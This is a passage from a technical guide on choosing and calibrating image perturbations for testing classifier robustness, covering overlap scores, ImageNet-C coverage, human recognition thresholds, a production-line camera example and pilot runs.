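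Screening for virulence makes more sense for a benchmark than for a test of one product. In a benchmark, harmless perturbations pull every model's average towards its clean accuracy and make the models harder to tell apart. In a product test, a flat curve is useful because an engineer who knows, for example, that accuracy holds down to a JPEG quality of 30 can choose a cheaper data link. If the list has to be shorter, screening with several models, including the one under test, is safer, as is keeping one strong level of each perturbation that would otherwise be dropped.

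### Overlap between perturbations

Two perturbations overlap when models that resist one tend to resist the other. To find such pairs, Laugros and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of noise and tested them on the others. Their standard network had accuracy ratios of 0.79 to 0.87 across three kinds of noise, while networks trained on one kind reached 0.96 to 0.99 on the other two. Similarly, the standard network's ratios ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across four blurs, while networks trained on one blur reached 0.89 to 0.98 on the other three. They kept only Gaussian noise and defocus blur to represent these groups, which cut the list to ten perturbations.

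The same researchers later turned this comparison into a number, in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. For two perturbations, 1 and 2, the overlapping score is

O = max{0, ½ · [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}

R₂(m₁) is the accuracy ratio under perturbation 2 of m₁, a network trained on perturbation 1, and s is a network trained only on clean images. Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other perturbation by the gain from training on the one being tested. A score of 0 means training on one gives no protection against the other, and a perturbation compared with itself scores 1.

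For example, in the 2019 figures, training on defocus blur raised the ratio under zoom blur from 0.80 to 0.94, and training on zoom blur itself raised it to 0.98, so the first fraction is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. Training on zoom blur raised the ratio under defocus blur from 0.61 to 0.89, and training on defocus blur itself raised it to 0.98, so the second fraction is 0.28/0.37, or 0.76. The overlapping score is about 0.77.

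Overlap can distort a benchmark's average. Eight of ImageNet-C's 15 perturbations overlap the most: the three noises, four blurs and pixelation. The overlapping-score study compared a standard network with one trained using DeepAugment, a method that creates varied training images by distorting the internals of another network. DeepAugment lowered error, measured relative to an older network's, by 22 points on those eight perturbations but by only 10 on the other seven. A model can therefore rank higher mainly because it resists noise and blur.

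The study also found two perturbations that didn't overlap with any of the 15. One replaces the edges of the image with a uniform border, and the other adds a square obstruction. The DeepAugment network did worse than the standard network on both, by 7 and 9 points. A dirty lens or a badly placed bracket could similarly block part of a real image, and a good ImageNet-C score doesn't show that a classifier can handle this.

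Measuring overlap takes a lot of computing, because each perturbation needs its own trained network. The ImageNet-C analysis took 30 trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. Most testers will do better to use published groups. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, 2021) sorted 40 perturbations into six categories by their overlapping scores. Five have an obvious visual meaning: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture that they expected to split up if they added more perturbations.

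They then checked the categories on 21 networks. Networks that did well on one perturbation tended to do well on others in the same category, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 between categories. This is a good reason to include at least one perturbation from every relevant category before adding a second from any of them. Sets of six perturbations drawn from all six categories also predicted robustness on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, slightly better than sets of six drawn from two categories, with average correlations of 0.757 and 0.695.

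A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation between networks unexplained. One type of blur is enough for a rough comparison of models, but testing a model for a particular camera requires the blur that camera produces.

### Sorting by physical cause

A photograph can be blurry because the lens was out of focus, something moved during the exposure, or the camera's software smoothed away noise. The results may look alike, but defocus depends on the aperture and distance, and motion blur depends on speed and shutter time. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* therefore classifies every perturbation by both its source and its visible effect. The four sources are the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing that produces the image file, and the transfer of data through the rest of the system. The eleven effects include noise, blur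 and occlusion.

Combining sources and effects gives 12 main groups. "Causal" refers only to where a perturbation starts, not to why a model fails. Some perturbations have mixed origins and are placed by convention. The paper uses the scheme to label 59 existing perturbations: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality and 16 that imitate camera or system failures.

Sorting a list by the taxonomy makes gaps easy to see, though it doesn't determine which perturbations to test. If the list contains nothing from the transfer stage, the tester can ask whether the cable or circuit board ever damages an image. The taxonomy also helps the tester find people who can supply realistic values, since a lens engineer will know the focus tolerance and a line manager will know the conveyor speed.

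Sorting perturbations by cause can conflict with the non-overlap criterion. Laugros and colleagues would keep one blur, while a tester sorting by cause might keep two or three. I would decide based on the purpose of the test. One blur is usually enough for comparing published models, but an engineer testing one camera needs to know both how far the focus can drift and how fast the object can move, and each requires its own curve. Even strongly overlapping perturbations can affect the same model very differently. Defocus and zoom blur have an overlap score of about 0.77, but the standard network's accuracy ratios were 0.61 under one and 0.80 under the other.

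### Deriving tests from operating conditions

Current guidance starts from where and how the system will operate. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, describes two ways to do this. A top-down process divides the intended domain into parts, which for a self-driving vehicle could be weather, lighting and road conditions. A bottom-up process starts from observed problems, such as failures reported from the field, and uses them to find perturbations that nobody had listed.

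The draft recommends starting a project with the top-down approach and describing each type of challenge, how much it varies, how intense it gets and why it is there. It then requires developers to measure the effect of each perturbation separately wherever possible, and to test meaningful combinations. The December 2025 text was still open to change. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a final draft registered for formal approval.

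The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a machine-learning component must work as expected. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that this description must also guide how data is selected, collected and prepared. Torens and Gupta (2025) give altitude range, lighting, rain, snow and fog as possible parameters. According to Stefani (2026), applicants must show that the domain is complete by proving that they have verified the system across all relevant operating conditions. EASA has also begun turning its guidance into formal rules, starting with a public consultation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

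The tester has to turn each operating condition on the list into specific perturbations by working out how it changes the camera's image. "Lighting", for example, could mean a darker image, lower contrast, more sensor noise or all of these, depending on the camera. The hazard checklist and the causal taxonomy are both useful for this step.

### Overlap with the model's training

Many developers use data augmentation, which means training classifiers on altered copies of their images. If the test contains the same alterations, a good result may not carry over to alterations the model wasn't trained on. Researchers therefore often remove the test perturbations from the training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that removing exact matches isn't enough to solve this problem.

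In one experiment, networks were trained on images made by overlaying several shifted or otherwise warped copies of a photograph. These networks did much better than a standard one under motion blur, although their training included no blur. Overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred image. Networks trained with colour changes showed no such gain.

To test this more widely, the authors combined nine basic transformations into 512 training schemes. They measured how close each scheme came to each of 15 test perturbations, using distances between the features that a separate network extracts from the images. For 12 of the 15, schemes that came closer to the perturbation tended to produce lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. In a training set that mixed impulse noise with motion blur, error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. To check for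 overlap, a tester therefore needs the full augmentation settings, including operations that the training code rarely applies.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark. They created 30 new perturbations, selected the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strengths so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

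| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new perturbations, where it did worse than AutoAugment despite beating it on ImageNet-C. All the augmentation methods did worse on the new perturbations, by 0.7 to 7.3 points, while five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline. This makes it unlikely that the new perturbations were simply harder.

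Overlap between training and test perturbations inflates a model's results by an amount that varies from case to case. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained two variants of a classifier that detects missing, extra or wrongly combined parts in photographs of products. They trained the first with brightness changes and zooming out, over the same ranges as the test, and the second without these or related changes such as contrast and sharpening. Each test photograph was randomly left unaltered, darkened or reduced in size.

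They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a faulty product a higher anomaly score than a good one, where 50% is chance. The variant with overlapping augmentations scored 94.9% on clean images and 94.1% in the mixed test, a loss of 0.8 points. The variant without them scored 93.2% and 92.5%, a loss of 0.7 points. Four detectors that compare each image with normal examples lost 9.7 to 34.1 points. Overlap therefore explains very little of the robustness in this case, although both variants also trained on blur and noise, which may have helped. Efe and Temizel based their robustness claim on the variant without overlap, which is good practice whenever a developer has the resources to train a second model.

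A tester who can't retrain the model can mark each perturbation as identical to a training augmentation, similar to one or unlike any of them, and report the groups separately. A perturbation that occurs at the site belongs in the test even if it overlaps with the training augmentations. If the lights in a factory get dimmer, for example, it makes sense to train and test on dark images. But success on dark images is then weak evidence that the model will cope with changes nobody anticipated.

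### Example: a camera on a production line

In a hypothetical inspection system, a monochrome camera mounted 500 mm above a conveyor belt photographs plastic pump housings, and a classifier sorts them into "complete", "screw missing" and "seal missing". A hood keeps out daylight, and an LED lamp runs at full power. The exposure time and sensor gain are fixed, with the exposure at 2 milliseconds, and the images travel uncompressed over a cable. Each pixel covers 0.2 mm. The test photographs were taken with the belt stationary, but in use it moves at 0.5 metres per second.

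Working from the lamp to the image file gives this list:

| Perturbation | Situation on the line | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening | The lamp ages and gathers dust | Sweep |
| Motion blur | The belt moves during the exposure | Sweep, along the belt only |
| Defocus blur | Vibration can loosen the focus ring | Sweep |
| Rotation | The guide rails let housings turn by a few degrees | Sweep |
| Obstruction | Oil and dust settle on the camera window | Sweep, with screws and seal visible |
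| Noise | Fixed gain keeps it low, but the sensor can warm up | Test one level |
| Zoom-out | A technician may refit the camera slightly too high | Test one level |
| Brightening | The hood blocks daylight and the lamp is at its maximum | Leave out |
| Colour shift | The camera is monochrome | Leave out |
| JPEG compression | The images are uncompressed | Leave out |
| Snow, frost and fog | The line is indoors | Leave out |
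| Vertical flip | Flipping the image doesn't show the underside of a part | Leave out |

The operating conditions determine the motion blur. The belt moves 1 mm in 2 milliseconds, which smears the image by 5 pixels. Defocus stays on the list even though it overlaps with motion blur, because they have different remedies. A shorter exposure reduces motion blur, but a technician has to correct the focus.

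Obstruction can hide the parts that an image's label depends on. If artificial dirt covers an empty screw hole, nobody can tell from the image whether the screw is missing, so the script should keep the screws and seal clear. Efe and Temizel avoided brightening for a similar reason, because clipping can erase parts, and avoided zooming in because it can crop parts at the edge. Mounting this camera 10 mm too high shrinks the image by only 2%, so one level of zooming out is enough.

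Laugros and colleagues used vertical flips to represent parts that arrive upside down. Flipped images represent these housings poorly, because an upside-down housing shows its other side. The team could photograph 50 upside-down housings in an afternoon and test the classifier on those.

No perturbation on the list comes from image processing or data transfer, which the causal taxonomy includes. The list leaves out compression artefacts because the images are uncompressed, but a loose cable could still corrupt part of an image. The tester should ask the maintenance team whether this happens and, if it does, add one test with damaged strips.

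The training settings affect how the team interprets the results. If the developers trained the classifier with random rotations and Gaussian blur, the rotation sweep and both blur sweeps test kinds of change that it was trained on. The team keeps these sweeps because rotation and blur occur on the line, but the darkening and obstruction sweeps give better evidence of how the classifier handles unfamiliar images.

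The list of perturbations should also change once the line is running. ISO's bottom-up process would start from the images that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if a new lubricant leaves shiny patches on the housings, the team should add glare to the list, which nobody could have predicted from the original description of the line.

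## How strong can a perturbation be before the test stops being fair?

As a perturbation gets stronger, it can stop preserving the label, either by making the object unrecognisable or by making the image show something else, as when a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. In a test with equal numbers of all ten digits, a classifier that reads turned 6s as 9s and turned 9s as 6s loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, even though those readings are correct.

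### When the label changes

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid test image as one to which a person can confidently assign one of the classifier's labels. The image doesn't have to be realistic. A digitally altered dog can look very artificial and still obviously be an animal. But a valid image can still carry the wrong label, because a 6 turned upside down is a readable 9. The tester therefore needs to check that people can label the image and that their label matches the original.

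How far an image can be perturbed before its label becomes wrong depends on the classes. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees can help when training on most kinds of image, but that large rotations are usually unsafe for text and digits. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) leaves out rotation when training on photographs of house numbers, because it can turn a 6 into a 9. It also leaves out sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. Both papers discuss training, but their examples are relevant to testing because test images also need correct labels.

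Software can calculate the limit for some perturbations, such as shifts. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) shifts handwritten digits by at most 2 pixels and points out that each image also has its own limit. The digit stays whole as long as the shift is no larger than the blank margin on the side it moves towards. A tester could use the smallest margin in the test set as the limit for every image. Blur, noise and fog have no equivalent of a margin, so the tester has to find out how strong each can get before people stop recognising the object.

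### Measuring visual change

A parameter value is a poor scale for human limits because, as with brightness, the same setting can help one photograph and harm another. Hu and colleagues therefore compared each perturbed image with its original and calculated a visual change, Δv:

Δv = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image
Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original is still available in the altered image. It models damage as a weakened signal with added noise, and human vision as a further source of noise. A VIF of 1 means no quality has been lost, and a value above 1 means the change has improved the image. A second metric, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether people could see the change.

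The scale runs from 0 (no loss of visual information) to 1 (complete loss). *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph with three amounts of artificial frost, which score 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96. An object may still be easy to recognise at a high score, because a rough outline may be enough, so the researchers also needed an experiment with people.

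### The experiment on human limits

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to decide whether photographs showed a car. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fairer, and a noise pattern appeared between images to limit further processing in the brain.

For each of their eight perturbations, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and perturbed ImageNet photographs. They drew the parameter values at random and made sure the pairs covered every achievable amount of visual change. Five people judged each image, which produced 40,000 answers for perturbed images and 40,000 for originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, because someone who has seen the clear version can recognise a much worse one. The researchers used qualification tests and sanity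 checks to remove people who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

People's answers for the original photographs provide the baseline, because people who see a photograph for a fifth of a second make mistakes even when it hasn't been perturbed.

To find the limit, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual change, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They used a one-sided binomial test to compare human accuracy in each interval with the baseline. This test calculates how often chance alone would produce so few correct answers. Suppose people classify 95% of the originals correctly and an interval contains 100 answers. Chance alone would produce 91 or fewer correct answers about 6% of the time, so 91 would not count as a drop. It would produce 90 or fewer only about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% cut-off, so an interval with 90 correct answers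 would mark the limit. The paper states its 0.05 rule the other way round, but it describes the threshold as the point where human performance drops significantly.

The limit therefore depends partly on the size of the experiment. With 1,000 answers in the interval instead of 100, accuracy just under 94% would count as a drop, so a larger study could set a lower limit for the same perturbation. The human-tolerated range is where this experiment detected no decline, but a small decline may begin inside it.

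The researchers also calculated a consistency threshold, the point where people start to give a different answer for the perturbed image than for the original, whether or not either answer is right. The baseline is how consistent people's answers are for the 5% of pairs with the least visual change. They repeated the experiment with four perturbations on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. The table gives the visual change at each threshold.

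| Perturbation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB changes | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
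| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

These are the values in the paper's own table. A worked example in its text gives slightly lower figures for brightness, 0.8 and 0.86.

People could still pick out cars when defocus blur had removed almost all the information that VIF measures, probably largely because a blurred outline is often enough to tell a car from something else. It would not be enough to tell two similar dog breeds apart, so a classifier with fine-grained classes needs lower limits. Under contrast changes, people's answers became less consistent at 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77. This can happen when new correct answers roughly offset new errors.

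The thresholds seem stable for new images of the same kind. When Hu and colleagues recalculated the human performance curves from random subsets of 60% of the images, the confidence intervals overlapped those for the full data. But the thresholds don't transfer to a different kind of image. The threshold for JPEG compression is 0.94 on ImageNet and only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The researchers say that the human data apply only to the task, the kind of image and the perturbations in the experiment.

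### Turning a threshold into a top level

To convert a Δv threshold of 0.98 into a maximum blur width, the tester has to blur the test images at several widths, calculate Δv for each image and count how many exceed the threshold. Suppose 1% of images exceed it at σ = 6 pixels, 4% at σ = 8 and 30% at σ = 10. A top level of σ = 8 would be reasonable, because at most 4% of the images at that level could cause an unfair error.

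The alternative is to keep σ = 10 and discard the images that exceed the threshold. Hu and colleagues similarly test models using only images generated within the human-tolerated range. This works for a single pass-or-fail result, but in a sweep each level would contain different photographs, and the curve could rise or fall only because the hard ones had been discarded.

Their pass-or-fail rule requires a model to be at least as accurate on perturbed images within the range as on the originals. None of the 13 models they tested met it with 95% confidence, but a model can fail after losing very little accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell by only 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The rule adds 1.645 standard deviations to the loss and requires the total to be zero or less. With that much variation, a model would have to be a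 full point more accurate on the noisy images to pass. ResNet-50 had already scored 99.53% on the originals, so it could improve by less than half a point. The size of the loss is therefore more informative than whether the model passed. On CIFAR-10, for example, contrast changes lowered one network's accuracy by 8 points.

### Does ImageNet-C stay within the human range?

Hu and colleagues compared their limits with the five fixed severities in ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and found that the benchmark ranges rarely matched what people tolerate. In ImageNet-C, the brightness range is wider than the range people tolerate, while the ranges for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost are narrower. In the CIFAR-10 version, the ranges for brightness and frost are too wide, and those for contrast and JPEG compression are too narrow. The images also cluster around certain amounts of visual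 change, so averaging over them gives those amounts extra weight.

Shen and colleagues measured the gaps in more detail. They divided the scale of visual change into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. They then compared the share of bins covered by ImageNet-C with the share covered by their own test images, which they made by drawing parameter values at random from the whole range.

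| Perturbation | ImageNet-C | Random parameter values |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 39% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

The random version covered more with 50,000 images per perturbation than ImageNet-C did with 250,000. Coverage alone doesn't make a test fair, because the last few bins contain images that people can't recognise. But the benchmark provides no evidence for the bins it misses. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so it can't show how a model handles mild noise.

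For defocus blur, ImageNet-C has no images below 0.2 or above 0.8, although people could still recognise cars at 0.98. *SwordBench* drops severity 5 for every perturbation, which may be right for noise but looks too cautious for defocus blur, at least if the classes are as easy to tell apart as cars and other objects. The tester should decide for each perturbation separately, because severity 5 causes a different amount of visible damage in each.

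### Comparing people and models over the whole range

Shen and colleagues tested the entire scale of visual change from 0 to 1 and compared each model with people at every point, so they didn't have to choose a cut-off based on human limits. If people also fail at a visual change of 0.97, a model's failure there doesn't count against it in the comparison.

The study covered 14 perturbations:

- noise: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform
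- blur: glass, Gaussian, defocus, motion, median and a plain blur
- others: brightness, frost, colour jitter and changes to hue, saturation and value

The 7,718 participants again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but this time they chose from 16 classes. They gave about 70,000 answers for perturbed images and 50,000 for originals. The larger choice makes the results more relevant to ordinary classifiers than those from the earlier car task, though 16 broad classes are far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000.

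For every bin of visual change, the researchers calculated the share of correct answers and fitted a smooth curve that could only go down. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale, with every amount of visual change weighted equally. They then measured how much of the human area a model matched:

human-relative index = 1 − (area where people lead ÷ area under the human curve)

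A value of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every strength. A separate index measures the area where the model is more accurate than people, so higher accuracy at one strength can't cancel out lower accuracy at another. Under frost, for example, a standard ResNet-50 had an area of 0.43 and a human-relative index of 0.52. These figures imply an area of about 0.81 for people.

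None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise. Three matched human consistency, and the same three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Of all the perturbations, blur produced the largest gap between people and models. The human curves fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point that varied with the perturbation. With uniform noise, human accuracy began to fall at about 0.8.

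The superhuman results under heavy noise suggest that an image can still contain enough information for a network to identify an object when people no longer recognise it. Beyond the human limit, it is no longer reasonable to demand a correct answer, though a network may still give one.

The study also found that the human curves for the four noises were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for all the blurs except motion blur. A tester who has human data for Gaussian noise could therefore use it for shot noise as well and save the cost of another human experiment. Each noise still needs its own model curve, because the models' performance varied across the noises, and most did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

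Neither study covers rotation, shifts or zoom, because VIF can't measure geometric changes. A tester can still run the same kind of recognition experiment without VIF. For rotation, the horizontal axis can show degrees, because ten degrees of tilt is the same in every photograph.

### Cheaper ways to set the limit

Few teams can recruit thousands of participants, but Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) used only three assessors for *PerturbationDrive*, a framework for testing driver-assistance systems. Each assessor independently increased a perturbation's strength until they could no longer tell from the image what a driver should do. The three then agreed on a cut-off, and the researchers set the maximum just below it and divided the range into five equal levels.

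The criterion is good because it concerns the decision the system has to make. A driver may not need to identify a distant car's model, but does need to see that the lane is blocked. However, the procedure may set the limit too high. An assessor who starts with a clear image and gradually makes it worse already knows what it shows, and will probably recognise it for longer than someone who sees only the damaged version. The researchers also didn't use this procedure for their moving overlays, such as rain and smoke, where the levels run from 20% to 100% opacity.

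A small team can avoid the problem by showing each person each photograph only once. With 200 photographs, five levels and five colleagues, each colleague can see every photograph at a different level from the others. This gives 200 answers per level and takes each person about 17 minutes at five seconds per image. If human accuracy is around 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to find a large drop. The answer options should include "can't tell", to separate images that nobody can recognise from images that now show something else. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) gave its assessors a similar option.

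Other methods need no human answers for individual images. Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022), in *DiverGet*, used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, to limit perturbations of satellite-style images with hundreds of colour bands:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the average squared difference between the original and perturbed pixels. A lower PSNR means a bigger difference. The researchers started with the full range of each parameter and narrowed it if the PSNR was generally low. During the tests, they also discarded any image below 20 decibels (dB), a threshold their domain experts recommended. Checking each image is useful when a test combines several perturbations, because the result can be unreadable even if each perturbation is within its own limit.

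In an ordinary 8-bit image, a PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 25.5 grey levels per pixel. PSNR is a poor guide to whether a person can recognise the object. Adding 30 grey levels to every pixel gives a PSNR of 18.6 dB if nothing clips, so the rule would reject a photograph that only looks a little brighter. In the pump-housing example, a patch of dirt 20 pixels square could hide the only screw hole in a 224-pixel image. If the dirt changes the pixels it covers by 200 grey levels, the PSNR is 23.1 dB and the image still passes. Dodge and Karam found that people could easily see through noise with a standard deviation of 90, which has a PSNR of only about 9 dB before clipping.

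The rule makes more sense for Haj Yahmed and colleagues' own images, because people can't judge those at a glance and their experts helped design both the perturbations and the threshold. For ordinary photographs, PSNR is better used to flag suspicious images for a person to check.

Matching two perturbations on a simple image statistic doesn't make them equally hard. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of finding people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, simulated smoke and dust leave nearly the same contrast at the strongest level (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39% of the people under one and 6% under the other.

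Automated validators are designed to recognise invalid images directly. The validators that Riccio and Tonella tested learn to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, then reject any new image that they reconstruct badly. They accepted 84% of the images from five test generators and agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. But they check only whether an image resembles the training data, so they can accept a 6 that has become a 9. They can also reject a readable image because it is unusual, and a perturbation sweep consists largely of unusual images.

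### Human ability or operating conditions?

The obvious objection to all these limits is that human vision doesn't determine how much a camera's images will be distorted in use. If the belt in the pump-housing example smears the image by 5 pixels, the team needs to test at 5 pixels and somewhat beyond, in case the belt speeds up. Testing up to 30 pixels would waste effort, whether or not people could still recognise the housing at that level.

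Hu and colleagues drew parameter values uniformly in their human study, but acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Shen and colleagues, who also ran a human study, say that a tester could give heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic. Such weighting changes how much each strength counts, but in a product test the operating conditions should usually set the top level too. An engineer can often get that level from a data sheet or an afternoon of measurement, which takes much less work than a human experiment.

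Human limits are more useful when the operating conditions are unknown. A benchmark has no deployment site, for example, and a phone app may receive photographs of almost any quality. Human limits also suit a system that takes over a task from people, because it is reasonable to expect it to handle any image those people could recognize. A limit based on the model's own accuracy can't replace a human limit, because it shows where the model fails but not whether the failure was avoidable. Levels chosen only because they look mild to severe are based on neither human limits nor expected conditions. *AegisBench* acknowledges choosing its levels this way and does not claim that they match real incidents.

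Sometimes the operating conditions go beyond what people can recognise. An outdoor camera, for example, will capture some images in which fog hides everything. The tester should include those levels but report them separately from the rest of the curve. Accuracy is the wrong measure there, because no correct answer can be expected, and an accuracy curve would miss a fault such as 0.98 confidence on an image that shows only fog. The tester should instead check whether the classifier's confidence falls far enough for the system to reject the image or call a person.

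Human vision can also be too lenient a standard. A photograph with its pixel values multiplied by 0.1 looks almost black on a screen, but software can stretch the remaining grey levels back to a visible range. If such images occur at the site, it is fair to expect a classifier to use that information even if an inspector could not.

### Testing past the limit on purpose

Some benchmarks go past the limit to leave room for better models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C has become too easy because models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen blur, noise and compression. They designed six artificial perturbations that such collections are unlikely to contain, including mosaics of small pictures and overlapping geometric shapes. Each has five levels, and they tuned the strongest so that either people or a ViT-B network performed no better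 than chance, which is about 6% correct with 16 classes.

They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and completed 11,400 trials in total. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. A benchmark restricted to images that people can recognise would leave models little room to outscore people. The strong perturbation levels also separate models that score similarly on easier tests. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images.

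The designers intended a person or a model to fail at the strongest of these levels, so low accuracy there is not evidence of a defect. The scores are useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but not for deciding whether a classifier is good enough for a particular camera.

Testing past the limit of human recognition is fair only when the perturbation hides the object, because the original label is still correct for any model that can find it. If the perturbation turns the object into something else, a better model gets a lower score for recognizing the change. Even a benchmark that goes past the human limit should therefore leave out half-turns of handwritten digits, which turn a 6 into a 9.

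## How do pilot runs against the model set the range?

Human limits and operating conditions show how strong a perturbation may reasonably get, but not where a particular classifier starts to fail. Suppose people can recognise the objects up to a blur of 10 pixels, but the classifier's accuracy has already dropped to chance at 3. In a sweep with a level at every whole pixel up to 10, the last seven levels would only repeat that result. A pilot run can find where the model fails with little compute. The tester runs the model on a few hundred images at widely spaced levels and uses the rough response curve to choose the range for the main sweep.

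### What to look for in a pilot

The pilot should show where accuracy starts to fall, where it falls fastest, and where it reaches chance. Most levels of the main sweep should lie between the first and last of these points. One or two milder levels are useful because they show how much the images can change before accuracy drops. One level at chance accuracy is enough, since stronger ones would only repeat the result.

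With K equally common classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/K, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for ImageNet. In an unbalanced test set, accuracy can level off at a different value, because a classifier that can't recognize the object may give the same answer every time. If 90% of the pump housings in a test set are complete, a classifier that always answers "complete" scores 90%, and its curve looks normal. To detect this, the tester can count how often the model gives each answer at the strongest pilot level.

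### Raising the strength step by step

Laugros and colleagues used a model to set the bottom of each range and human viewers to set the top. They started with a very weak perturbation and gradually raised its strength until the accuracy of their standard network, a ResNet-18, started to fall. That strength became the lower bound. They then raised it further until the images became visually disturbing to people, and made that the upper bound. For obstruction, which used a square mask, the range was 5% to 15% of the image size. They set a range for every perturbation on their list except the vertical flip, which has no strength to vary.

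The description of the procedure gives no figure for how large a drop counts as the start of the fall or how many viewers must find an image disturbing, so two teams could follow it and arrive at different ranges. "Disturbing" is also a looser standard than "unrecognisable", so the upper bound may be well below the point where people can no longer recognise the image.

Laugros and colleagues started the range where accuracy begins to fall. This suited them because they summarised each perturbation in a single accuracy ratio, but a response curve should also include some of the weaker strengths, where accuracy is still flat. The lower bound also depends on which network is used to set it. Their attack-resistant networks lost more accuracy under brightness changes than the standard network did, so accuracy in those networks may have started to fall at strengths below the range.

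### How the shape of the curve affects the pilot

As a distortion gets stronger, a classifier's accuracy may stay fairly level and then drop sharply, or it may fall from the start. In *AQuA*, Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) measured both patterns while developing a filter for poor video frames. They distorted ImageNet photographs and tracked a classifier's accuracy, which started at about 90%. Accuracy fell when they made the images darker or brighter than normal (a brightness index of 1), but it dropped steeply only past 1.25. With motion blur and defocus blur, even slight increases lowered accuracy, and the decline was almost linear. Four other classifiers showed similar trends.

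A tester who piloted brightness only at 1 and 2 would find a large loss but not where it began, and would need to add levels in between. Darkening and brightening need separate pilots. A blur curve like the one in *AQuA* starts to fall at the weakest blur, and no stretch is much steeper than the rest, so there is no threshold to find and the pilot mainly helps to set the top of the range.

Paul and colleagues also found that software for rating image quality is a poor substitute for running the classifier. For motion blur, ratings from the program BRISQUE had a rank correlation of only 0.1 with the classifier's confidence in the correct class. NIMA, a neural network, also did very badly on motion blur and reached about 0.5 on compression. A tester who set the range from such ratings could easily miss the part of the curve where accuracy falls.

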